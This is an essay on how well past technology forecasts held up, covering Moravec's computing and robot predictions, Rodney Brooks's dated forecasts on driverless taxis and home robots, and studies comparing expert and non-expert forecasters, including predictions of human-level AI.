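In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted how quickly computing would get cheaper, and he was roughly right. He also predicted when robots would use that computing power to cook, clean and run errands, but most of those dates have passed without such robots appearing. Genome scientists similarly expected cheap sequencing to improve medicine sooner than it did.

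Moravec made his forecasts in two books for general readers, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). The forecasts are easier to check than those in most robotics books because he gave dates and showed his calculations.

### How much computing does a brain need?

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) traced his forecasts to the early 1970s, when he was working on computer vision with a mainframe far too slow to do it in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence but that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec thought it needed more computing power, and he tried to work out how much.

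He first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, which gave about a trillion operations per second. In the mid-1980s he redid the estimate from the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an excerpt from *Robot*, gives the later version of this calculation:

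1. The retina divides an image into about a million patches and checks each one for edges or movement about ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1 million × 10, or a billion instructions per second. Engineers write this as 1,000 MIPS, for million instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

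In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10 trillion. He changed the method because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain works roughly as the retina does. The later estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, and Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was counting on efficient programs that would reproduce what thousands of neurons do together.

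Chess gave some support to Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He reckoned that Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of a brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak evidence.

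An error in Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would not have changed his predicted dates much. He believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year by the late 1990s, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes little more than three years. He could therefore raise his estimate tenfold between the two books and still expect hardware that matched the brain by about 2030.

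### When the computers arrived

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that, if the trend in computing power per dollar continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 trillion operations per second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The supercomputer came early, as he reported in 2004 that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations per second.

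Personal computers were even further ahead of Moravec's forecast. In 2017 the chip maker Nvidia released a $699 graphics card that could do about 11 trillion calculations per second. In *Robot*, Moravec raised the figure tenfold, to 100 trillion, again for about $1,000 and by about 2030. Nvidia's fastest card for home computers passed that speed in 2025, at a list price of $1,999. Graphics cards reach these speeds only by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks need that kind of arithmetic, but the cards are less flexible than the general-purpose computers Moravec had in mind.

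Grace (2015) checked Moravec's forecast of computing prices at its halfway point. Hardware that could do a billion calculations per second cost about $3, compared with about $1 on an extension of the graph Moravec drew in 1997. At the rate of progress Grace used, Moravec was about two years too early after 18 years, which is very good for a forecast of this length.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec predicted a supercomputer with enough power for human-level AI for 2010, but he did not expect anyone to use such a machine to imitate one person. Some readers think he predicted human-level AI itself for that year. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fictional Moravec announces "strong AI" for "2010 or thereabouts". The publisher's description of *Mind Children* gives forty years for human equivalence, which means 2028.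 In the book itself, Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and he also wrote that machines would become as complex as people "within the next century". None of these deadlines has passed, so the absence of human-level AI in 2010 should not count as a failed prediction.

### The robots that were due

Moravec based his dates for robots on the same curve. He compared the power of future computers with that of animal brains, and expected robots to gain each animal's abilities at about the time a suitable computer became cheap. The figures below come from his 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots*, and the dates come from *Robot*.

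| Generation | Date | Computing power | Comparable brain | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 5,000 MIPS | Lizard | Does simple chores by following fixed programs |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Mouse | Learns from success and failure on the job |
| Third | 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulation first |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Human | Reasons and generalizes |

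Moravec (1991) described the first generation more fully in *The Universal Robot*, an essay that appeared between the two books. He expected robots of about 2000 to 2010 to have "the personality of a washing machine" and to clean bathrooms, weed lawns, tune up cars and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients.

The computers for this generation of robots were ready on time. The Foresight Institute quotes Moravec's comparison of a 2008 personal computer with a brain weighing a tenth of a gram. He equated 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry with 1,000 MIPS, so such a computer had about 5,000 MIPS, the amount he had set for a lizard. But in 2010 the best robots a household could buy vacuumed floors or mowed lawns. That year researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, taught a two-armed robot to fold towels it had not seen before, but it took about 25 minutes per towel.

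| Forecast | Due by | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10 million supercomputer does 10 trillion operations per second | 2010 | One costing about $6 million did so by 2004 | True |
| A $1,000 personal computer does the same | 2030 | A $699 graphics card did so in 2017 | True |
| A general-purpose robot is usable in the home | 1998 | Nobody sold one | False |
| A small robot vacuum maps a home, recharges itself and empties its own dust | 2010 | Some models mapped and recharged by 2010, but self-emptying became common only after 2018 | Weakly true |
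| First-generation robots do most simple chores | 2010 | Robots cleaned floors and cut grass | False |
| Second-generation robots learn on the job | 2020 | Laboratory robots did, but hardly any on sale | Weakly false |

The forecast for 1998 comes from a reader's review, collected under *Mind children*, that quotes page 23 of the book. Both forecasts about computers came true, but only one of the four about robots did.

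The vacuum cleaner was Moravec's best robot forecast. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 4*, described a low machine called Dustbot that would find its way with cameras, clean under furniture and return to a dock to recharge and empty itself. Today's robot vacuums are much like this, except that they lack the arm Dustbot would plug into wall sockets when its battery ran low. He was also right about some things other than robots, such as computer glasses, mentioned by Kirkus Reviews (1988), that would map their wearers' surroundings so that they could never get lost. Phones now do this.

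About a year after *Robot* came out, Moravec delayed his date for larger robots by ten years. In his December 2000 paper *Robots*, he predicted a mapping vacuum cleaner by 2010 and robots that could do most simple chores by 2020. But the version of his article on Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* page still gives 2010 for the larger robots, although he had updated its comparisons to 2008.

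### Why faster computers were not enough

Moravec had good reasons to connect robots with computing power. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Laboratories went from using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The computing power available to researchers began to rise in the 1990s, and robots quickly improved. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle with a 25-MIPS laptop drove itself for more than 95% of a trip from Washington, D.C., to San Diego. Moravec expected the next hundredfold increase in computing power to bring a similar jump.

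He also wrote in 1999 that mechanical arms good enough for manual work already existed and that only the artificial brain was missing. But Rodney Brooks, who has built robot arms and humanoids since the early 1990s, predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. If Brooks is right, a robot in 2010 would have struggled to chop beef no matter how fast its computer was.

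The economist Robin Hanson challenged the assumption about computing in a 1998 exchange with Moravec, asking whether laboratories should then give supercomputers to a few researchers and dismiss the rest (Hanson and Moravec 1998). Moravec gave part of the answer in the same exchange when he wrote that intuitive skill requires trillions of operations per second and also "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". The builders of language models found terabytes of text on the internet, where people had been writing for decades. Nobody had stored a comparable record of what hands feel and do when they button a shirt, and trends in computer prices could not be used to predict when somebody would.

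Moravec thought computing power was the main obstacle to capable robots. He wrote that if he was wrong, people would someday find animal or human skills that robots still lacked even with enough power to match a whole brain. Computers that match a human brain have been affordable only since about 2025, so it is early to apply this test to human skills. Computers that match a lizard's brain were available by 2008, but robots with a lizard's skills have still not arrived.

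Moravec's prediction about reasoning may prove more accurate. In 1991 he wrote that reasoning programs 40 years later "should be quite superhuman", and by 2026 AI systems had already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. He had noticed that it is easier to make computers reason than to make them see and move, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox. Yet he expected robots to cook dinner about 20 years before programs reasoned better than people.

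McCarthy avoided such errors by giving a very wide range. Muehlhauser (2016) found a 1978 article that reported him as saying domestic robots were "anywhere from five to 500 years away". This was of little use for planning a business, but a reader who believed McCarthy would have been less surprised by the next 48 years than one who believed Moravec.

### Engelberger, Warwick and *Flesh and Machines*

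Joseph Engelberger co-founded Unimation, which put the first industrial robot to work at a General Motors plant in 1961. His book *Robotics in Service* (1989) is mainly about jobs outside factories, such as carrying supplies in hospitals, cleaning buildings and helping elderly people at home. Most of these are plans rather than dated forecasts, so we can't calculate a hit rate. The simpler ones worked. Engelberger's own HelpMate robot carried meals and medicines along hospital corridors in the 1990s, and robots now clean floors in shops and airports. Personal care has proved much harder. According to Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, there was still no solid demonstration in 2026 of a robot helping someone into bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet.

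Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, built small wheeled robots and worried about what they would lead to. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he described a scenario for 2050 in which machines have taken control and people serve them. That date is 24 years away, so nobody can judge its accuracy yet.

Brooks argued in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that within 20 years the boundary between real machines and the robots of science fiction, with their emotions and desires, would break down. The fairest verdict is "cannot decide", because he gave no way to tell whether the boundary had broken down. Many people have formed attachments to chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, the year of his deadline, and a generous scorer might count that, but Brooks was writing mainly about robots with bodies. His company, iRobot, did better with a modest product, the Roomba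 vacuum cleaner, which it launched in 2002.

### Predicting what will not happen yet

By 2018 Brooks had become much more careful. On 1 January that year he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review it every year until 2050. At the time, Elon Musk and others were promising fully self-driving cars within a year or two. Brooks published the predictions and reviews on his blog rather than in a trade book, but few insiders have left such a clear record.

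Brooks used three labels for his predictions. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, or not before 2050. The tables he published in 2026 contain 36 NET dates and 10 BY dates.

A "no earlier than" (NET) date is much easier to get right than a prediction that something will happen. A prediction of NET 2028 is wrong only if the event happens before 2028, so it is right even if the event never happens. An author who gave every invention a date of NET 2100 would almost never be wrong, but readers would learn almost nothing. A hit rate based mostly on NET dates is therefore not comparable with Kurzweil's, because he had to be right that things would happen.

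In the summer of 2026 Brooks judged seven predictions before their dates had passed, because he thought the results were no longer in doubt.

| Event | Prediction | Position in mid-2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | The market leader planned to reach ten in 2026 | Right |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027 | No city had considered it, except perhaps Singapore | Right |
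| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | They made up less than 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind | Right |
| Robots carry parcels from the van into the house | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Right |
| Regular orbital flights for paying customers | NET 2027 | No regular service | Right |
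| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | BY 2026 | Both companies had paused their flights | Too optimistic |

Of Brooks's predictions judged so far, all six "no earlier than" predictions were right and the single "by" prediction was wrong. He says another "by" prediction, a ban on human drivers by 2031, is "in grave danger". Brooks seems no better than other insiders at predicting the date by which something will happen, though two cases are too few to be sure.

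Brooks's comments suggest that he expected many of the events to follow soon after their "no earlier than" (NET) dates. He gave NET 2030 for an expensive robot that can find its way around almost any home, and now says that this date is "in real danger" because no laboratory has shown one. A delay cannot make a NET date wrong, so the remark makes sense only if he also thought the robot might appear around 2030. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

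The NET dates were still useful where many people expected a technology sooner. Brooks recalls that some readers took great offence at his forecast for electric cars. He also predicted driverless taxis in ten major cities NET 2025. Waymo, the leading company, served five in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026, so his limit was only about a year too early. An investor in 2018 would have learned a good deal from that date. His NET 2021 date for a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars was also right, but no such lane has opened, and the date didn't indicate how long the wait would be.

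### When is a taxi driverless?

Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with pickup and drop-off anywhere in even a limited part of a major US city would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Taken at face value, the prediction was wrong by eight years.

Brooks argues that the self-driving cars companies were promising in 2018 have not arrived, because those cars were supposed to drive without human help and Waymo's still rely on three groups of people. Customer agents answer passengers who report a fault. Remote staff look through the cameras and give instructions, such as to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers, who find jobs through an app called Honk, earn about $20 for small tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger has left open.

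Waymo's cars rely on human staff more than a passenger might notice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked many junctions. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from staff. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

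Even so, "weakly false" is the better rating for the prediction. The remote staff advise the car but do not steer it, and most readers in 2018 would have called a car with an empty driver's seat a driverless taxi. A San Francisco taxi driver who relied on Brooks's date would have expected eight more years without this competition.

Brooks also changed the definition between predictions. For the forecast about 50 cities, he counted services with remote helpers, since he would be right even on that easier standard. The same standard would make the 2032 prediction a miss. A scorer should use one definition throughout, though this is one error in a long list and Brooks explained openly what he was doing.

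Brooks's best-known success raises a similar problem. In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Brooks counts large language models as the next big thing, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. Language models were certainly big and arrived on time, but they are hard to describe as "beyond" deep learning because, as he explains, they are built from the same kind of network with many more layers.

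### Taxis, home robots and humanoids in 2026

Driverless taxis were a limited service in mid-2026. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars caused hours of traffic jams in San Francisco as crowds gathered for fireworks. Amazon's Zoox ran smaller services in two cities. Brooks dismissed Tesla's taxis because they still had a person in a front seat or in a following car. He thinks whether the business makes money will depend on how often humans have to intervene, since conventional taxi firms have no remote staff to pay.

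Home robots still do single jobs. iRobot has put about 55 million cleaning robots in houses, by Brooks's count. Moravec predicted that his first generation of robots would cope with stairs, clutter and narrow gaps and also tidy up, but no company sells a machine that can do all of this.

Humanoids attract far more money than they did when Moravec and Brooks wrote their books. One company's chief executive has said they will be in 10% of American households by 2030. Brooks finds this implausible. In January 2026 he wrote that companies' live demonstrations of handling objects relied on remote operators, that batteries lasted minutes, and that robots that fell over needed a person to pick them up. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest, because his company Robust AI sells wheeled warehouse robots,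 but heads of humanoid companies have made similar complaints. A founder quoted by The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

Humanoids will also have to be reliable. Moravec reported in 1999 that customers wanted mobile robots to go six months without a serious fault, and routinely rejected ones that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over somebody's foot.

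## Did insiders predict better than outsiders?

Gates, Collins and Moravec were insiders, and all three predicted new tools better than they predicted how soon those tools would change people's lives. Their mistakes don't show that outsiders would have done better. A fair test would need many forecasts on one subject from both insiders and outsiders, and one panel to score them without knowing who wrote them. Each existing study meets only some of these conditions, and several draw on articles and official reports as well as books.

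### Experience in the field

The largest direct comparison is Wise's study of American predictions made between 1890 and 1940. By the mid-1970s, fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. People who expected things to stay as they were did no better or worse than people who expected change.

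The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who scored Kurzweil's predictions) read the study a little differently. In *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980), he gave the number of predictions as 1,556 and wrote that people with experience in the relevant field "seemed to do slightly better" than those outside it.

Both descriptions are consistent with a gap too small to measure reliably. If insiders were right 45% of the time and outsiders 40%, and the predictions Wise studied had been split evenly between them, a standard significance test would have detected the gap only about half the time. It would almost always have detected a gap of 50% to 40%. Wise's result is good evidence against a large insider advantage, but little evidence either way about a small one. The result also isn't adjusted for the difficulty of the predictions. If engineers tended to make more specific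 predictions than journalists did, the two groups could have had similar hit rates but different levels of skill.

J. Scott Armstrong found much the same in other research. In a 1950 study, 26 experts in the natural and social sciences forecast 123 events in their fields, and expertise had a small but statistically significant correlation with accuracy. He concluded that a little expertise helps but more adds almost nothing. In one experiment he cited, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to short interviews with three clients, then predicted the clients' answers on personality tests. The psychologists did no better than the trainees, but both groups beat the undergraduates.

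If technology forecasting works the same way, a journalist who spends a year interviewing engineers might predict as well as they do. That is far from certain, because most of J. Scott Armstrong's evidence came from finance and psychology, and he accepted that his theory might not hold in every field. The expert advantage also appeared only in large samples, so a single expert's claim to be accurate has little practical value. The accuracy rate for a book with 30 scored forecasts has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, which would hide any advantage of the size he described.

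The management scientist Steven Schnaars recorded hundreds of predictions made in the 1970s in books, magazines and industry reports, according to *How accurate are the experts on TV?* (2012). About 80% were wrong, whether or not an expert had made them. That result is worse than Wise's, perhaps partly because Wise was looking back at least 36 years, while Schnaars was checking predictions from the previous decade or so.

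### The subject mattered more than the author

Wise also sorted the predictions into 18 areas of technology. The textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that 18% of the 22 housing forecasts were right, compared with 78% of the 18 forecasts about new materials. Those extremes come from small samples, and half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%. But the range is far wider than any difference Wise found between experts and non-experts.

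*The Year 2000* gives a cleaner comparison because the forecasters, the book and the judges stay the same. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, divided Kahn and Wiener's hundred predicted innovations into nine fields. His panel judged that about 80% of the predictions in computers and communications were correct. The figure was no higher than 50% in any of the other eight fields, which included health, aerospace, defence and materials. Kahn and Wiener were outsiders in nearly all of these fields, so their expertise cannot explain a gap of 30 points or more.

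The individual ratings show the same pattern. According to Muehlhauser, three of the four best-rated forecasts were about cheap communications, business computers and satellite broadcasting, and the fourth was about lasers. Of the four worst, two were about human hibernation and one was about using nuclear explosives for mining and power generation. Albright suggested that trends such as Moore's law might have made computing easier to predict. People outside the industry could also have used that trend in 1967.

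On computing, the outsiders Kahn and Wiener scored about twice as high as Kurzweil did with his predictions for 2009, 42% of which volunteers judged true or mostly true. That doesn't make them better forecasters, because "pervasive business use of computers" by 2000 is a much easier target than computers in jewellery by 2009, and they allowed 33 years for it.

Later studies also found information technology easier to predict. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* gave forecasts made in the 1990s for 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76, with significantly better results for "informational" technologies than for "physical" ones. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, but they could not explain why from their data. Moravec's predictions about computers fit this finding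 much better than his predictions about robots.

A subject that is easy to predict in one period may be harder in another. New materials had the best record among Wise's forecasts, but Kahn and Wiener got at most half of their forecasts about new materials right. Predicting pocket computers, as Gates did, was also a different task from predicting medicine, as Kaku did, so comparing their hit rates would mostly measure the difference between the tasks.

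### Asking experts or extending trends

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the length of time ahead had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate. But when forecasters relied on expert opinion, more of the predicted events eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

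The insiders' books match this rather well. Moravec used a curve to date cheap computing and did well, but he relied on judgement for robot cooks and dated them poorly. Collins correctly predicted that gene therapy would work, but he expected medicine as a whole to change far too soon.

However, the study compared methods rather than people. An engineer who extends a price curve and a journalist who copies the curve from a magazine are both using a quantitative method. The study's forecasts were also as likely to put an event too late as too early, whereas the popular books tended to put events too early, as Kurzweil, Moravec and Collins usually did.

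Mullins found that, among forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, 10 of 61 based on expert opinion succeeded (16%), compared with 38 of 80 based on quantitative trends (48%). A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so a 20-year forecast could be off by six years in either direction.

The gap is weak evidence against experts because it depends heavily on which documents the forecasts came from. Nearly all the expert forecasts were in a single 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Some of its entries are hard to interpret. For example, it forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, though the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Half of the trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on urban and rural population, which changes slowly.

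In Mullins's figures, 34 of the 65 checked forecasts (52%) in two documents about space by NASA, an insider, succeeded, compared with 12 of 32 (38%) by Kahn and Wiener, who were outsiders. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in samples this small, and the subjects differed too. Unlike the outsiders, NASA could also help make its own forecasts come true, as could Collins when he promised the human genome by 2003.

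### Experts and non-experts on human-level AI

For several years, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to offer strong evidence for doubting that AI researchers could predict their own field. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range, and compared the 62 they classed as expert with the 33 they classed as non-expert.

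Experts' and non-experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive looked almost identical. Among the experts, 21 of 62 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-experts (39%). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing to such predictions.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column for whether the person was an expert. Eight columns recorded how people had reached their predictions, and one of these was labelled "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had treated everyone marked in that column as an expert and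 everyone else as a non-expert.

The "expert" label covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who built a model to support a predicted date therefore went into the "non-expert" group. Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks were each in both groups because they justified their predictions differently on different occasions.

Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but thought that the 2012 paper's broader conclusion still held, because experts disagreed widely with one another and many past predictions had failed. Psychologists had also found that people develop reliable judgement mainly where they get quick and frequent feedback, which nobody gets about the arrival of human-level AI. These are good reasons to distrust the dates experts predict, but they don't show that non-experts do equally well.

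AI Impacts found clear differences when it sorted the predictions by their authors' occupations. The median dates below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* and cover only predictions made since 2000. AGI researchers are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
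| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups do not divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. Futurists, who were mostly outsiders, gave nearly the same median as AGI researchers, while other AI researchers expected to wait about 20 years longer. AI Impacts suggested that one reason people who work on a technology may expect it soon is that those with the most optimistic guesses are the most likely to enter the field. Guesses vary even when they are unbiased, so this selection will make the field's members too optimistic on average.

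The table shows that the groups disagreed, but not which was right, because none of the median dates has arrived. After the progress of the past few years, 2101 looks by far the worst of the four. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* similarly says that the heads of AI companies have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the AGI researchers and the futurists will have done equally well, and both will have beaten the general public by decades.

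### Luu's case for deep knowledge

Luu compared individual authors to find out which ways of predicting work. To avoid choosing people for their results, Luu began with futurists on a Wikipedia list. None of them had a good record.

Kaku had the lowest accuracy of the predictors given a percentage, at 3%, even though *Visions* was meant to bring insiders' knowledge to general readers. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists over ten years and described the result as "an emerging consensus among the scientists themselves". He contrasted it with predictions by journalists and other mere "consumers of technology". But he chose which ideas to emphasize. He expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020 and fibre optics to survive, and Luu attributed both predictions to Kaku's enthusiasm for anything that depended on quantum effects.

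Luu stopped reading *Visions* somewhere in the middle and left out statements that something "may" happen. Giving full credit for one half-right prediction would have raised the score from 3% to 6%, so the sample was at most a few dozen statements.

Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) scored 10%. Dixon drew on conversations with hundreds of senior executives and extended existing trends. Phone lines were getting cheaper, so he expected homes to have a great many of them by 2005. He also expected paper-thin display sheets to be in significant use by then. He correctly predicted that people would back up their data online, but his reasoning was wrong. He thought the alternative was thousands of floppy disks, although Zip disks, which held about 70 times as much, were already common.

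Luu found Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) and John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* (1982) mostly too vague to score. Toffler often picked trends that were about to end, such as the rapid increase in the speed of travel. Naisbitt identified trends by measuring how much space newspapers gave to each subject. The one concrete prediction Luu found in his book was wrong, but his general picture of a shift from industry to information was better than most. A reader in 1982 could have learned something from it, even though it was too general to count toward a hit rate.

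Luu contrasted these writers with people who knew their subjects deeply. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who worked at Amazon and Google, got 50% of his predictions right. Luu thought Microsoft's leaders had an "uncanny" sense of which technologies would matter, though their internal memos were too vague about dates to score. In Luu's view, both benefited from the huge amount of information flowing into their companies, knew enough to filter it, and learned from their mistakes.

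Luu's best example of such knowledge concerns computer chips. Around 2000, Kurzweil argued from a curve through past data that computing performance was growing faster than exponentially. Engineers knew that one cause of the growth was about to run out, which nobody could have seen from the curve alone. As transistors shrank, they had needed proportionally less power, so designers could run chips faster without overheating them. The end of this effect, known as Dennard scaling, was so widely expected that university courses covered it, and clock speeds leveled off a few years later.

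The example has limits, since Moravec also relied on a curve and his forecast of computing prices held up well. But it suggests that the label "insider" is too broad. Kurzweil had spent decades building software that recognized text and speech, which taught him little about how transistors behave. The useful knowledge may be of the particular mechanism behind a trend. A scorer would have to judge each forecaster's understanding of that mechanism before seeing the results, though, because afterwards it is too easy to decide that anyone who was wrong understood it poorly.

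A more serious weakness, which Luu acknowledged, is that the poor predictors came from an independent list, while Luu picked the good ones from memory. People remember engineers who were right and forget the rest, so the comparison would favour engineers even if they were no better at forecasting. The material also differed, since the futurists were selling books to the public while Microsoft's executives were writing to colleagues whose money and jobs depended on accurate predictions.

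Luu gave the highest score, 100%, to Bryan Caplan, an economist rather than a futurist or engineer. Caplan mostly looks for other people's rash predictions and bets against them. Like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, this is a good way to be right, but it depends on someone else making a bold forecast first.

### Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Wells

Karnofsky and Arb took a kinder view of outsiders. Arb's researchers spent about eight weeks searching 475 files of non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and Karnofsky focused on predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. He found that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about a third of the time. He called the overall record "fine", or at worst mediocre.

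Some of the correct predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and photographs and read passages from books. Karnofsky thought Clarke's correct predictions were less remarkable. Many of Clarke's forecasts concerned the details of rocketry, and he was the closest of the three to an insider on that subject, since he had proposed a system of communications satellites in 1945.

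Karnofsky avoided choosing authors because they had been right, but one reader objected that choosing famous authors may have favored accurate ones anyway, because a science fiction writer whose predictions soon looked silly would probably not have remained one of the "Big Three". Others disputed individual scores. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that one radar network with an electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct, then agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader complained, but the reader still thought it was a complete miss.

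H. G. Wells, who had trained as a biologist, scored even higher with *Anticipations* (1901). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, Paul Crabtree found that about 80% of the book's dozens of predictions were at least partly right. Luu used a stricter standard, giving Kaku's half-right prediction only half credit.

| Author and material | Position | Scorer | Share right |
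|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, *Anticipations* | Outsider | Crabtree | About 80%, at least partly |
| Kahn and Wiener, 100 innovations | Outsiders in most fields | Albright's panel | About 45% |
| Asimov, non-fiction | Mostly an outsider | Arb | About half |
| Clarke, non-fiction | Outsider, except on space | Arb | About half |
| Heinlein, non-fiction | Mostly an outsider | Arb | About a third |
| Dixon, *Futurewise* | Outsider | Luu | 10% |
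| Kaku, part of *Visions* | Outsider | Luu | 3% |
| Kurzweil, Wikipedia's list | Insider on computing | Luu | 7% |
| Kurzweil, forecasts for 2009 | Insider on computing | Two volunteer groups | 30% to 42% |
| Yegge, predictions about software and the internet | Insider | Luu | 50% |

Kurzweil's two rows show that a predictor's score depends heavily on who did the scoring and which predictions were on the list. Luu scored Kaku (3%) and Yegge (50%), while Arb scored Asimov (half) and Heinlein (a third), so differences between the two pairs mostly reflect differences between Luu's and Arb's scoring. Among the people Luu scored, Kurzweil, an insider, did about as badly as Kaku and Dixon, and only Yegge, whom Luu had remembered as a good predictor, did well.

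Famous arguments between insiders and outsiders don't show who predicted better either. Armstrong and his colleagues judged that Dreyfus, a philosopher, had been very prescient about the obstacles facing AI in the 1960s, when many researchers in the field were far too hopeful. Thirty years later Stoll was just as sceptical about video on demand, but Gates, who expected it to succeed, was right. People remember both cases because one side was so clearly wrong, which makes them a poor sample.

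### Kurzweil on computing and biology

Comparing one author's predictions in two fields is a better-controlled test, because the temperament, style and scorers stay the same. Kurzweil was an insider on computing and an outsider on biology. If working in a field helped him predict it, his computing forecasts for 2019 should have been more accurate than his biological ones.

Armstrong published the average rating of each of the 105 statements in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, but he did not sort them by field. The results below include the extremes he singled out in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) and several other forecasts for 2019.

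| Forecast for 2019 | Field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People use near-unbreakable encryption, but privacy remains a major issue | Computing and society | Average of 1.4, where 1 is true and 5 is false |
| Computing is everywhere, so a student without a computer is rarely a problem | Computing | Assessors disagreed more than on any other statement |
| Electronic devices have fully replaced spinning disks | Computing | The second-greatest disagreement |
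| Carbon nanotube chips are the prevailing type | Computing | No sign of them |
| Software teachers conduct most learning, and people rarely use paper books | Computing and education | False |
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images | Computing | Unanimously false |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | Biology | 78.9 years in the United States |

*Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) judges his forecast of software teachers wrong because nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as they would to a person. Language models have since made that much easier to imagine, but they arrived a few years after the forecast's deadline.

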